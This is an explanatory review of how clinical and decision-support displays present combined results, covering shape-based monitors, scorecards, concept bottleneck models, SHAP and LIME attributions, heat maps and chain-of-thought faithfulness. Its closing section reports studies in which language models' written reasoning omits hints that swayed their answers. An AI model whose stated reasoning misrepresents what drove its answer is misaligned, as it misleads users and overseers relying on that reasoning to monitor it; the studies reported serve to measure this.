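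Despite this result, the manufacturer dropped the hexagon from its next machine because very few customers used it. In *The right picture is worth a thousand numbers* (2006), Drews and Westenskow suggested that clinicians' reluctance to change might have contributed, and identified a fault in how the hexagon was drawn. They still argued that numerical and waveform displays don't support anaesthetists optimally. An earlier study, *Evaluation of a graphical cardiovascular display in a high fidelity simulator* (Drews, Agutter and colleagues, 2003), gave some support to the idea that a display with emergent features helps clinicians detect and treat heart and circulation problems.

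More recent work replaces the polygon with a picture of a patient. The Visual Patient Avatar is an animated figure whose lungs move at the patient's breathing rate and which breathes out a cloud of carbon dioxide. Milovanovic, Braun and colleagues (2024), in *Avatar-based versus conventional patient monitoring with distant vision*, asked anaesthesia staff to assess 11 vital signs from across a hallway and analysed the answers of 28 participants. The staff saw a conventional monitor either alone or beside the avatar. From 8 metres, they assessed 74% more signs correctly with the avatar. From 16 metres in one scenario, the median number of correct signs rose from 1 to 9.

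The avatar's developers also tested an intensive-care version on an ordinary computer with 25 nurses and 25 physicians. *Avatar-based patient monitoring improves information transfer, diagnostic confidence and reduces perceived workload* (2023) reports that participants correctly assessed vital signs and installations, such as lines and tubes, at a rate 25% higher with the avatar than with a conventional monitor. They also felt more confident and reported less workload.

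These are good results for spotting abnormal signs, but neither study measured whether people combined the signs into a better diagnosis. The program also sorts readings into safe and unsafe before it draws the avatar. Milovanovic and colleagues mostly asked whether each sign was too low, safe or too high, so the program had already done part of the task for people who saw the avatar.

### What a shape can hide

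The fault that Drews and Westenskow found in the hexagon applies to any display of this kind. To make the shape regular for a healthy patient, the designer has to draw different kinds of readings on spokes of equal length. A dangerous change in one reading may then move its corner less than a harmless change in another, and an anaesthetist who has learned to look for a regular hexagon could miss the dangerous one.

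In the triangle for the infection case, how ill the patient looks depends on the scale. If the temperature corner sits at 37°C in a healthy patient and the spoke ends at 41°C, a fever of 39°C moves the corner halfway to the end. If the spoke ended at 45°C, the same fever would move it only a quarter of the way. The patient would look less ill, and the doctor could not tell from the triangle that the scale was the reason.

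The order of the spokes also matters once there are four or more. Suppose a chart has four spokes at right angles, with readings of 3, 3, 1 and 1 units. The polygon has an area of 8 square units if the two long spokes are neighbours, but 6 if they are opposite each other. A user who judges severity by the size of the shape will think a patient shown the first way is a third worse than one shown the second way, although their readings are identical. By ordering the spokes, the designer has in effect chosen a formula for combining the readings, probably without meaning to.

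Colour can distort attention in a similar way. The students in Andre and Wickens's first experiment normally recalled airspeed best, sensibly, since it mattered most to the stall estimate. When bank and flaps had their own bright colours and airspeed shared white with the irrelevant dials, recall shifted towards the less important gauges.

Plain numbers can also mislead people. *Healthcare information systems* describes a new monitor in a heart surgery unit that showed blood pressure as digits by default, whereas the old equipment had drawn a continuous trace. When a surgeon lifts the heart, the pressure can fall within moments. Anaesthetists had been able to read this fall from the trace, but the digits changed too slowly to keep up with it.

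Even a well-scaled shape shows only how far each reading is from normal, not how it changes the risk of infection. The slightly fast pulse lowers the risk in this case, but it pushes its corner outwards just as the fever does. A white-cell count raised by steroids does the same. A doctor who reacts to the swollen triangle would make the same mistakes more quickly than with a list.

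## Integrative displays, which show a combined result with its parts

Screen B avoids the triangle's mistake about the pulse. Its program gives each finding a weight, adds the weights to a starting value, and shows the total next to each finding's contribution.

### Adding up the contributions

Like the weights of evidence that Le and colleagues tested, the contributions are logarithms, so the program can add them. With natural logarithms, and a starting value in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), the infection case looks like this:

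| | Odds or likelihood ratio | Contribution in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting point (10% of comparable patients)** | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| **Fever** | 4 | +1.39 |
| **White-cell count** | 3 | +1.10 |
| **Pulse** | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| **Total** | 6 to 9 | −0.41 |

(The last digit of the total is off by one because of rounding.) The program converts the log-odds *L* back into a probability by calculating 1 / (1 + e^(−*L*)), which gives 40%.

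Suppose the laboratory then reports that the machine that counted the white cells was faulty. The doctor subtracts the white cell count's 1.10, which leaves about −1.50, or 18%. That is below the hospital's 30% threshold, so she waits for more tests instead of starting antibiotics. With screen C, she would know that the 40% was wrong, but not whether the right figure was 38% or 18%.

Whether the subtraction works depends on how the program has divided the credit between the findings. In the extreme case of overlap, the count adds nothing to the fever and the risk is 18%. A program could reasonably credit each with a ratio of 2 instead of giving the fever a ratio of 4, since the total would be the same. But a doctor who then removes the count's share gets 10%, when the fever alone still justifies 18%. It would be safer for the program to recalculate the risk without the count.

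Screen B also helps prevent the opposite mistake, counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a nurse mentions that the patient feels very hot, and the doctor raises her estimate. The program has already counted the fever, so if she counts it again at full strength, the log-odds rise to 0.98 and the risk to 73%. On screen B she can see the fever in the list and avoid this. The list is less helpful if the nurse mentions shivering, which isn't on it but overlaps heavily with the fever. The starting value can also reflect a fact that isn't listed. If the "comparable patients" are all recovering from surgery, a doctor who raises her estimate because of the recent operation counts it twice.

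Doctors think in percentages, but the number of percentage points a finding contributes depends on the order in which the program adds the findings. The white-cell count moves the risk from 10% to 25% if the program adds it first, and from 18% to 40% if it adds it last. In log-odds the contribution is 1.10 either way, but few people have an intuitive sense of what 1.10 means.

### Scorecards

A scorecard avoids the problem of units by replacing log-odds with small whole numbers. In the Apgar score for newborns, for example, a midwife or doctor gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs, such as heart rate and breathing, and adds up the points.

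To make a scorecard for the infection case, a designer could round the base-2 weights of evidence, so that one point stands for a doubling of the odds. Rounding changes only the weight for the white-cell count, from 1.58 to 2. The total of 3 points corresponds to a risk of 47%, which is 7 percentage points higher than without rounding. Smaller points are more accurate but harder to remember. With points half that size, the three findings are worth 4, −2 and 3, and their total of 5 corresponds to a risk of 39%.

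*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) mentions one kind of simple model, point systems that people can memorise, and cites evidence that simple, transparent models can be as accurate as complex ones. A scorecard also shows the rule applied to every patient, so hospital staff can debate the weights before anyone uses them.

Machine-learned models lack this advantage, but developers often try to restore some of it. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, reports that developers now routinely publish each input's contribution to a prediction, which can help a surgical team discuss a case and spot implausible model behaviour. But developers calculate these contributions after the prediction, so the figures only approximate what the model did.

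### Concepts that a person can check

A scorecard needs findings that somebody can enter, but a photograph provides only pixels, and a list of each pixel's contribution would be no use to anyone. Concept bottleneck models therefore predict in two steps. The first part of the model estimates whether the image has certain features that people recognise, called concepts. The second part predicts the answer from those concepts, typically by adding up weights as in the infection case.

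In symbols, the first part turns an image *x* into concept values *c* = *g*(*x*), and the second turns those values into an answer, *y* = *f*(*c*). The user can inspect *c*, replace any value that looks wrong, and have the program run *f* again. In an example from *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, the model misses a bird's striped chest and outputs the wrong species. When the user marks the striped chest as present, the model outputs the right species.

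The same paper tested the idea in two experiments with 705 people. In the first, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as time pressure and requests for a reply. In the second, participants told two species of sparrow apart. The model was right about eight of the ten items each person saw, and participants got no feedback on their answers.

| Correct answers | No AI | Answer only | Answer and concepts | Answer and editable concepts |
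|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Emails** | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| **Sparrows** | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

In the sparrow experiment, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people without AI. But neither group did significantly better than the group that saw only the answer, in either experiment. The best evidence that the concepts helped people catch mistakes comes from the emails that the model got wrong. People who saw the concepts judged 68% of these correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer (p = .047). The group that could also edit the concepts showed no significant gain on these emails, which makes the result harder to rely on.

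Editing the model's concepts helped more with birds than with emails. With birds, people changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong and 5% of those it got right, and they answered more accurately on the items where they changed something (88% against 79%). With emails, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones, and their accuracy did not improve. Whether an email creates time pressure is more a matter of opinion than whether a sparrow has a striped chest.

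About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did. Without them, the editing group's accuracy on sparrows rises to 86%, significantly higher than the answer-only group's (p = .049). This comparison favors the display, because it removes the less active people from only one group. The paper acknowledges this problem but suggests it is probably not the full explanation, since the same exclusion made no difference with emails.

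Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, found that people edit concepts for more than one reason. They ran one study with experts and one with lay people. When the experts changed a concept, they were correcting an error only about half the time. Otherwise they were adjusting features, which the researchers interpret as a way to learn how the model behaves. The experts also made fewer changes as they went on, possibly because they had understood the model or had lost interest. Furby and colleagues favour the first explanation because lay people kept making more changes when the concepts were wrong.

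How much a correction can achieve also depends on the task. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) replaced every wrong concept in a cancer-imaging model with the right one. The model's AUC (the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen patient with cancer above one without it) rose by 0.139 for lung nodules but by only 0.011 for masses in another set of scans. These figures assume that someone already knows which concepts are wrong, so a radiologist would probably gain less. A designer could at least direct the radiologist's attention to the concepts most likely to change the prediction, which is how *Measuring What Matters* (2026) chose what to correct when the number of corrections was limited.

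A more serious problem is that the model may use more than the displayed concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) points out that a model can bypass its concepts and draw on other information about the image. Correcting a concept then changes the result less than it should. One way to check for this is to enter wrong concepts on purpose. If the model's accuracy hardly falls, the displayed concepts have little effect on its answers.

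### One assessment for each kind of data

Some systems combine several kinds of data, such as scans, laboratory results and written notes. Designers can show the system's result from each kind of data alone, alongside its overall advice. They hope users will follow the advice when the separate results agree and look more closely when they don't.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested integrative displays in a preregistered experiment, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. They asked 240 people with some experience of used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. Everyone saw photographs of each car, its specifications and the AI's overall advice. Half also saw two separate assessments, one from the photographs and one from the specifications. Half of each group also got written explanations, making four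 groups of 60.

The advice came from GPT-5.1, a commercial language model. Three car experts decided the correct answers without seeing the advice. Each participant judged 16 listings, eight where the two assessments agreed and eight where they disagreed. Mishra and colleagues chose the listings so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time in both sets, so participants could not use agreement to tell whether the advice was correct.

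The experiment mainly tested whether the separate assessments would improve appropriate reliance, which equals the share of correct decisions when a task has two possible answers. That share rose by 2.2 percentage points, but the increase was not statistically significant (odds ratio 1.11, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.28, one-sided p = .074). The experiment was too small to reliably detect an effect below 3.7 points, so the separate assessments may still help.

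The effect on reliance was clearer. People who saw the separate assessments followed the AI more often, whether or not it was right. They followed right advice 74.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% (p = .004), and overrode wrong advice 35.8% of the time, compared with 41.9% (p = .040).

This helped slightly on balance only because the AI was right three times out of four. If we apply the earlier accuracy formula to these rates, the gain disappears when the AI is right about 55% of the time, and below that the extra information makes decisions worse. The rates might change with a worse AI, but the extra information would clearly be riskier. Even the group with both separate assessments and explanations was right only 66.9% of the time, so every group would have done better on average by always following the AI.

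Nearly all of the change in behaviour came from the listings where the assessments agreed:

| | Assessments agree: hidden | Assessments agree: shown | Assessments disagree: hidden | Assessments disagree: shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Followed right advice** | 70.8% | 80.0% | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| **Overrode wrong advice** | 37.5% | 25.0% | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Mishra and colleagues had predicted that the extra information would help more when the assessments disagreed. Instead, seeing that the assessments agreed made people a third less likely to catch a mistake, and seeing a disagreement changed almost nothing.

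Agreement between two sources can be good evidence if they make their mistakes independently. If each is right 75% of the time and the two answers are equally common, they will be right 90% of the time when they agree. If one copies the other, they will still be right only 75% of the time. The overlap between fever and white-cell count creates the same problem. Both of the separate assessments came from the same language model, so they could easily share its mistakes, but they looked independent on the screen.

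The design that makes this result convincing also limits it, because disagreement did not predict errors and people therefore lost nothing by ignoring it. In a real system, disagreement might well predict errors, and people who got feedback might learn to use it, but this study can't show whether they would. Mishra and colleagues also did not record whether participants looked at the separate assessments on each listing, so some may have missed the disagreement.

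The result is also harder to apply to screen B because Mishra and colleagues asked the language model three separate questions, about the photographs, the specifications and everything together. The overall advice was not a sum of the other two answers, so a user who saw "reasonable" from the photographs and "overpriced" from the specifications could not trace the overall advice back to them. In the infection case, by contrast, the doctor can subtract the 1.10 and get a new answer.

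The written explanations significantly increased the share of correct decisions (odds ratio 1.16, one-sided p = .025). But they too worked mainly by getting people to follow correct advice more often, with no sign that people got better at spotting wrong advice. Each explanation justified only its own assessment, so neither showed why the two disagreed. Mishra and colleagues suggest explaining the conflict directly, or showing the separate assessments only when they disagree. Hiding them when they agree would remove the false reassurance, although users might soon learn that their absence means agreement.

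### When the parts are right and the total is wrong

The concern that showing people how a formula works might stop them from noticing its mistakes goes back to Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some saw how the formula worked, such as that it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the predicted price. Both groups got the same predictions, so any difference between them came from the presentation.

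People who saw a formula with only two inputs were much better at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions for ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw only the output of an eight-input formula, and they would have done better on average by following them exactly.

The important test used an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula's price was far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula's workings corrected this price less than people who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that seeing so many numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they added a message saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People then made larger corrections, and the two groups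 no longer differed significantly.

The difference did not appear in the third experiment, where participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the formula. Making their own estimates may have led them to look at each apartment more carefully. So transparency doesn't always have this effect, and asking people for their own estimate first may prevent it. All the participants were lay people, and all four experiments used the same kind of formula for the same kind of decision.

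Seeing the parts hurt people here but appeared to help them with fraudulent emails, probably because the mistakes were of different kinds. With the emails, a person could compare a concept with the text and find that it was wrong. The apartment did have three bathrooms, and $350,000 was a sensible average for a bathroom, so each part was correct. The error was in adding the parts together without considering how they fit. A list of contributions is well suited to finding a faulty white-cell count, but every entry can look fine when the program fails to account for two findings meaning something different in combination.

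### What clinicians do with the parts

The clinical study closest to the infection case is *The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists' Trust*, by Katzburg, Roimi and colleagues. They gave 47 intensive-care doctors three cases and a simulated system that predicted bacteria in the blood. Some doctors saw the usual patient measurements beside the prediction, while others saw the ten inputs that mattered most to the algorithm, which doctors do not normally use.

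The doctors who saw the algorithm's own inputs reported less trust in the system (p = .05), but they agreed with its predictions about as often as the other doctors did. Katzburg and colleagues think the unfamiliar inputs may have confused the doctors and confirmed their impression that the system was a black box. Every prediction was accurate, so the study can't show whether either display would help a doctor catch a bad one. It does show that displaying the parts of a result is of limited use if the reader doesn't recognise them. Doctors can easily discuss fever and a white-cell count with a colleague, but inputs that improve a model's predictions may be harder to discuss.

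Clinicians tend to say that explanations help. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, three kinds of explanation all increased clinicians' trust in a model and their understanding of it. One listed each input's contribution, another described what would have to change to alter the prediction, and the third gave rules. But such explanations may not help clinicians reject wrong advice. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a randomised study from 2023 by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased predictions made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and standard explanations did not prevent the harm. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly summarises this research as showing that nearly every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice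 from wrong.

Some recent results from physicians resemble the used-car results. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with help from a language model. Physicians who were initially wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it came with a supporting citation and 34% of the time without one. But physicians who were initially right resisted wrong advice 35% of the time when it came with a supporting citation and 92% of the time without one. The questions with supporting citations may have differed from the others in other ways, so the citations may not account for the whole gap. Still, a citation influences a reader much as a second assessment that agrees does, by making the advice look better supported.

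Physicians don't always follow poor advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical-care physicians difficult cases with advice that was often poor. Each treatment plan combined a decision about fluids with one about vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Physicians who saw a single recommended plan chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had followed every recommendation. When the recommendation was poor, they tended to choose a plan one step away from it, and these plans were optimal much more often than plans further away.

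The parts here make up the recommended action, not the reasoning behind it, but a doctor can use them in a similar way. She can keep the suggested fluids and change the drug dose. Whether the recommendation itself helps is less certain. Physicians without any AI advice chose optimally 47.1% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate with the recommendation (p = .077).

Showing the parts only on request might avoid some clutter and false reassurance. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. Heart specialists interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* wanted each input's contribution shown by default for a quick overview, and only the "what-if" explanations kept one click away, for cases where the prediction seemed doubtful.

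People don't always look at the parts of a result when a display offers them. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* describes a hospital system that showed nurses, after an hour of training, what had contributed to their shift schedules. About half (82 of 156) looked at the contributions regularly. Those who looked more often were more satisfied, although satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look. The study did not test whether the nurses understood what they saw.

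## When a combined result can and cannot be split into parts

When the laboratory's counting machine turned out to be faulty, the doctor using screen B could subtract the white-cell count's contribution and get a new risk. This works only because the program adds up a separate term for each finding. Many programs have no separate terms, but their screens can still list contributions.

### The condition for a clean split

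A result splits cleanly when the model is a sum of functions of single inputs:

*f*(*x*) = *f*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … , with one function for each input.

Statisticians call this a generalized additive model. The functions can have any shape. A slightly fast pulse could lower the risk and a very fast one could raise it, and the result could still be split cleanly into parts, as long as the pulse's effect didn't depend on the temperature or any other input.

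An interaction is an effect that depends on two or more inputs together. Suppose drugs A and B are harmless separately but dangerous in combination. A program could score the risk as *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂, where *x*₁ is 1 if the patient takes drug A and 0 if not, and *x*₂ is defined the same way for drug B. The score is 1 for a patient on both drugs and 0 for everyone else.

Two inputs interact when the amount one changes the result depends on the other. Drugs A and B interact because drug A adds 0 for a patient who isn't taking drug B and 1 for a patient who is. The infection program also multiplied, but taking logarithms turned its odds into a sum. No change of scale can turn the two-drug score into a sum, because a patient on drug A alone has the same score as a patient on neither. On any scale, then, drug A adds nothing by itself but changes the score of a patient on drug B.

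### Sharing out a joint effect

A program can still give each drug a number. The best-known way is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, applies it to predictions by treating the inputs as the players. The share of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

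d is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the result when only the inputs in group S are present, minus the result when no inputs are present. The sum runs over every group S that leaves out input *i*. The fraction is the proportion of all possible orders in which the members of S, and no others, come before *i*. In other words, the program adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the result.

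| Order | Drug A adds | Drug B adds |
|---|---|---|
| **A, then B** | 0 | 1 |
| **B, then A** | 1 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | ½ | ½ |

Stopping either drug A or drug B would lower the risk to 0, but a doctor who sees "drug A: ½" would expect stopping drug A to halve it. The screen would show the same two halves for a different program, *f* = ½*x*₁ + ½*x*₂, where stopping one drug would leave a risk of ½. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that Shapley values divide every interaction evenly among the inputs involved, so no one can tell from a single patient's values whether the model contains interactions.

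Even a share of zero can mislead, because the input may still affect the result. Suppose a patient's risk score starts at 0. Drug A alone lowers it by 1 point, drug B alone does nothing, and taking both adds a further 2 points, so a patient on both has a score of 1. Drug A's share is −1 plus half of the 2 points from the combination, which is 0, but stopping drug A would lower the score from 1 to 0.

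In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that, for models as flexible as typical neural networks, the shares some methods assign to inputs can be no better than random guessing for answering a question like "would the risk fall if this input fell?" TheTheorems apply to methods whose shares add up to the result and which treat each input separately when the model is additive. These include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference case to the actual one. This is a worst-case result with exceptions, such as linear models, but they also found failures on eight standard datasets. They give the example of a clinical trial study in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results.

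The shares also depend on the reference point. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through the same multiplication with two reference points. If the patient has taken drug A for years and started drug B yesterday, a sensible reference point is a patient on drug A alone. Drug A's share is then 0 and drug B's is 1. Both splits are correct, each for its own reference point.

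A method that splits a score among inputs also needs a rule for leaving an input out. Suppose half the patients on a ward have a fever, and the same half have a high white-cell count. A program reads only the temperature and scores 1 for a fever and 0 otherwise, so the average score is ½ and a feverish patient is ½ above it. If the explanation method fills in a missing input with values from random patients, the fever gets the whole ½ and the count gets 0. If it infers a missing input from the ones it has, it can infer the fever from the count, so each gets ¼. The doctor would then see a contribution from a test that the program never used. *GRANITE* (2026) confirms that related inputs can make explanations disagree in this way even when the model has no interactions.

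### Why a user may be unable to take a result apart

In the two-drug case, the risk comes from the two drugs together, even though the calculation is simple and nothing is hidden. A screen could show this with a joint entry, "drugs A and B together: 1". Joint entries soon become unmanageable, however, because ten findings have 1,013 combinations of two or more, including 45 pairs.

The commercial secrecy mentioned earlier is a different obstacle. If a vendor uses a simple additive scorecard but shows only the total, publishing the weights would turn screen C into screen B.

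The parts may also be separate and public but too numerous to follow. The result of an additive model with 5,000 inputs splits exactly into separate terms, and a doctor could check any one of them, but she couldn't check them all during a shift. More disclosure won't help her, although a model with fewer inputs might.

Hospitals can sometimes avoid interactions by switching to an additive model. Bordt and von Luxburg compared an additive model with three kinds of more complicated model on four datasets. The additive model did fairly well, although a model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate on the more complex datasets. But one method that relied heavily on interactions tended to do worse than the additive model.

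### Lipton's decomposability

"Decomposable" has an established meaning in this field that differs from its use in "non-decomposable display". *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, and simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.

An additive model with 5,000 inputs is decomposable if each input means something to the reader, but it isn't simulatable. A short formula whose inputs are obscure statistical constructs is simulatable but not decomposable. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey that tested simulatability by asking people what a formula's output would be, and decomposability by asking how the formula would behave as one variable changed.

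The two-drug rule is both decomposable and simulatable in Lipton's sense, since anyone can understand "both drugs together" and check it, but its result still can't be split cleanly between the drugs. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) is closer to the additivity condition, because it uses generalized additive models as its example of decomposability and points to their lack of interactions.

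Lipton also warns against reading too much into parts that look intuitive. A model's weight for flu vaccination could be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A doctor would be wrong to take a positive weight to mean that vaccination causes flu, even though the model is additive and she can see every term.

### What attributions measure, and how to test them

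Feature attributions are numbers that assign a share of one prediction to each input. SHAP's are Shapley values or approximations to them. LIME, the other widely used method, creates many slightly altered versions of the patient's record, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original record. Its attributions are the formula's coefficients. According to *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), these coefficients don't add up to the prediction, and they can differ between runs for the same patient because each run creates different altered versions.

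An attribution is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model behaves for the case in question. Researchers test this by changing inputs and watching the output, but their tests can conflict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine three:

- Sufficiency: keep only the inputs that the explanation names. The result should hardly change.
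- Comprehensiveness: remove the inputs that the explanation names. The result should change a lot.
- Infidelity: alter some inputs and compare the change in the result with the change that the attributions predict. The error should be small.

Suppose an explanation for the patient on both drugs names only drug A. Removing drug A lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the explanation is perfect on comprehensiveness. Keeping only drug A also lowers the score from 1 to 0, so it fails completely on sufficiency.

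An attribution's infidelity depends on which changes the tester makes. If the tester stops one drug at a time, attributions of 1 and 1 predict the fall exactly, while the Shapley values of ½ and ½ predict only half of it. If the tester stops both drugs at once, the Shapley values predict the fall exactly, while attributions of 1 and 1 predict a fall of 2, which is twice the actual fall.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that researchers have to justify a test by what the explanation is for, and apply this argument to the letters that US lenders must send to people they refuse credit. For a doctor who wants to know which drug to stop, testing one drug at a time is more relevant.

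### How often attributions disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a refused loan where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Most of the data scientists compared explanations by the top inputs, their order and their direction, because the raw numbers from SHAP and LIME measure different things.

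More recent results vary in how closely SHAP and LIME agree. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), on credit risk, the two methods shared eight of their top ten inputs but ordered them differently, and LIME's first input was SHAP's eleventh. In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, they picked the same top three. *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models* reports rank correlations between them from 0.24 to 0.83, depending on the model. A user can therefore be somewhat more confident about which inputs are near the top than about their exact order, but can't be certain of either.

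Interactions between inputs may explain some of the larger gaps between methods. Kishore and Navaneethan (2026) studied a diabetes model with 12 inputs in *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*. SHAP ranked high blood pressure first, while a method that shuffles one input at a time and measures the loss of accuracy ranked it last. Kishore and Navaneethan attribute this to blood pressure's joint effects with related conditions. That is plausible, but the correlations between the methods were not statistically significant, and the paper gives inconsistent figures for them.

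Attributions can also shift when only the format of the data changes. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), researchers sorted numerical inputs into bins. With three bins, about 5% of SHAP's total attribution typically moved, enough to reorder inputs in the middle of the ranking but not at the top. The prediction often hardly changed. With five or more bins, LIME's attributions changed no more than they did when the researchers simply reran it.

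Attributions can disagree even when no method is at fault. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models on 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictions could have substantially different attributions, especially if the models were of different types, such as tree-based and linear. Each attribution might be faithful to its own model, but a doctor who reads it as an explanation of the patient's illness could get a different explanation from each vendor.

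### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that mattered to a prediction. One common type, the saliency map, shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Lipton notes that moving a single pixel can produce a very different map.

The example of the two drugs shows how narrow this kind of measurement is. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are doses between 0 and 1, the sensitivity to drug A equals the dose of drug B. For a patient on neither drug, both sensitivities are 0, so a map would make both drugs look harmless and would not show the danger of combining them.

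Researchers can test a heat map by covering the highlighted area and checking whether the prediction changes. But a covered image may look unlike anything in the training data, so the patch itself may change the prediction. Another test, called Remove and Retrain, takes more computation because it deletes the highlighted areas and trains the model again. If accuracy hardly falls, those areas weren't very important.

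*Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) compared three models that read lung scans for cancer. Their predictions correlated above 0.99, but the LIME maps of what they relied on correlated below 0.26. The paper concludes that the models were using completely different parts of the image. That is a serious possibility, but the study used scans from one site and only one explanation method, and LIME's instability could account for some of the difference.

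Producing several maps and trusting them when they agree can also fail. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a paper on detecting floods in radar images, warns that methods can agree closely and all be wrong, much like the used-car assessments.

### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can list its reasons in fluent sentences, which look more like the parts of a result than a table of numbers does. But the list is also text the model generated, and nothing in the format ties it to the calculation that produced the answer. The list can include reasons that played no role in the answer or omit something that did. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) treats these as the two common ways an explanation can be unfaithful.

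In the best-known test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint toward a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert prefers B. If the model switches to B, the hint influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

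Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, so low faithfulness isn't inevitable. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working text but only 28.6% of their final answers. Final answers are usually much shorter, which may explain part of the gap, but they are what many users read.

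These rates are rough. Young cites earlier work in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The test also covers only influences that researchers plant, so a model that mentions every hint could still leave out other influences.

Other tests alter the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several, including inserting a mistake into the reasoning or replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the reasoning. *Position* (2026) describes another approach, which is to change a fact cited as decisive in the reasoning and check whether the answer changes to match.

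Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of individual steps in a model's reasoning. They stopped the model at each step of a mathematics problem, let it finish 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one solution, two steps looked almost the same, each suggesting there might be an error. The first had no effect, and the second increased the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to 94%.

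Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. They did better than a simple baseline but fell far short of the limit set by the measurements. A model trained for the task came close to that limit on wrong answers but still did poorly on right ones. These were small models doing mathematics, and a large model discussing a patient may behave differently. Still, a doctor who reads such reasoning can't assume that the most convincing step was the one that mattered.

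### When an approximate account can still help

An account can get the amounts wrong and still be useful. The Shapley values put both drugs at the top of the list. A doctor who knows that two contributions may stand for one joint effect would check whether the drugs interact and find the problem. Lipton likewise argues that a model can inform a doctor by showing her similar past cases, without revealing how it works. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that written reasoning can help people monitor a model even when the reasoning doesn't exactly match the model's computation.

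This defence is reasonable, but it depends on users knowing the limits. Even specialists often don't know what to do with them. Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of explanations that disagreed and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

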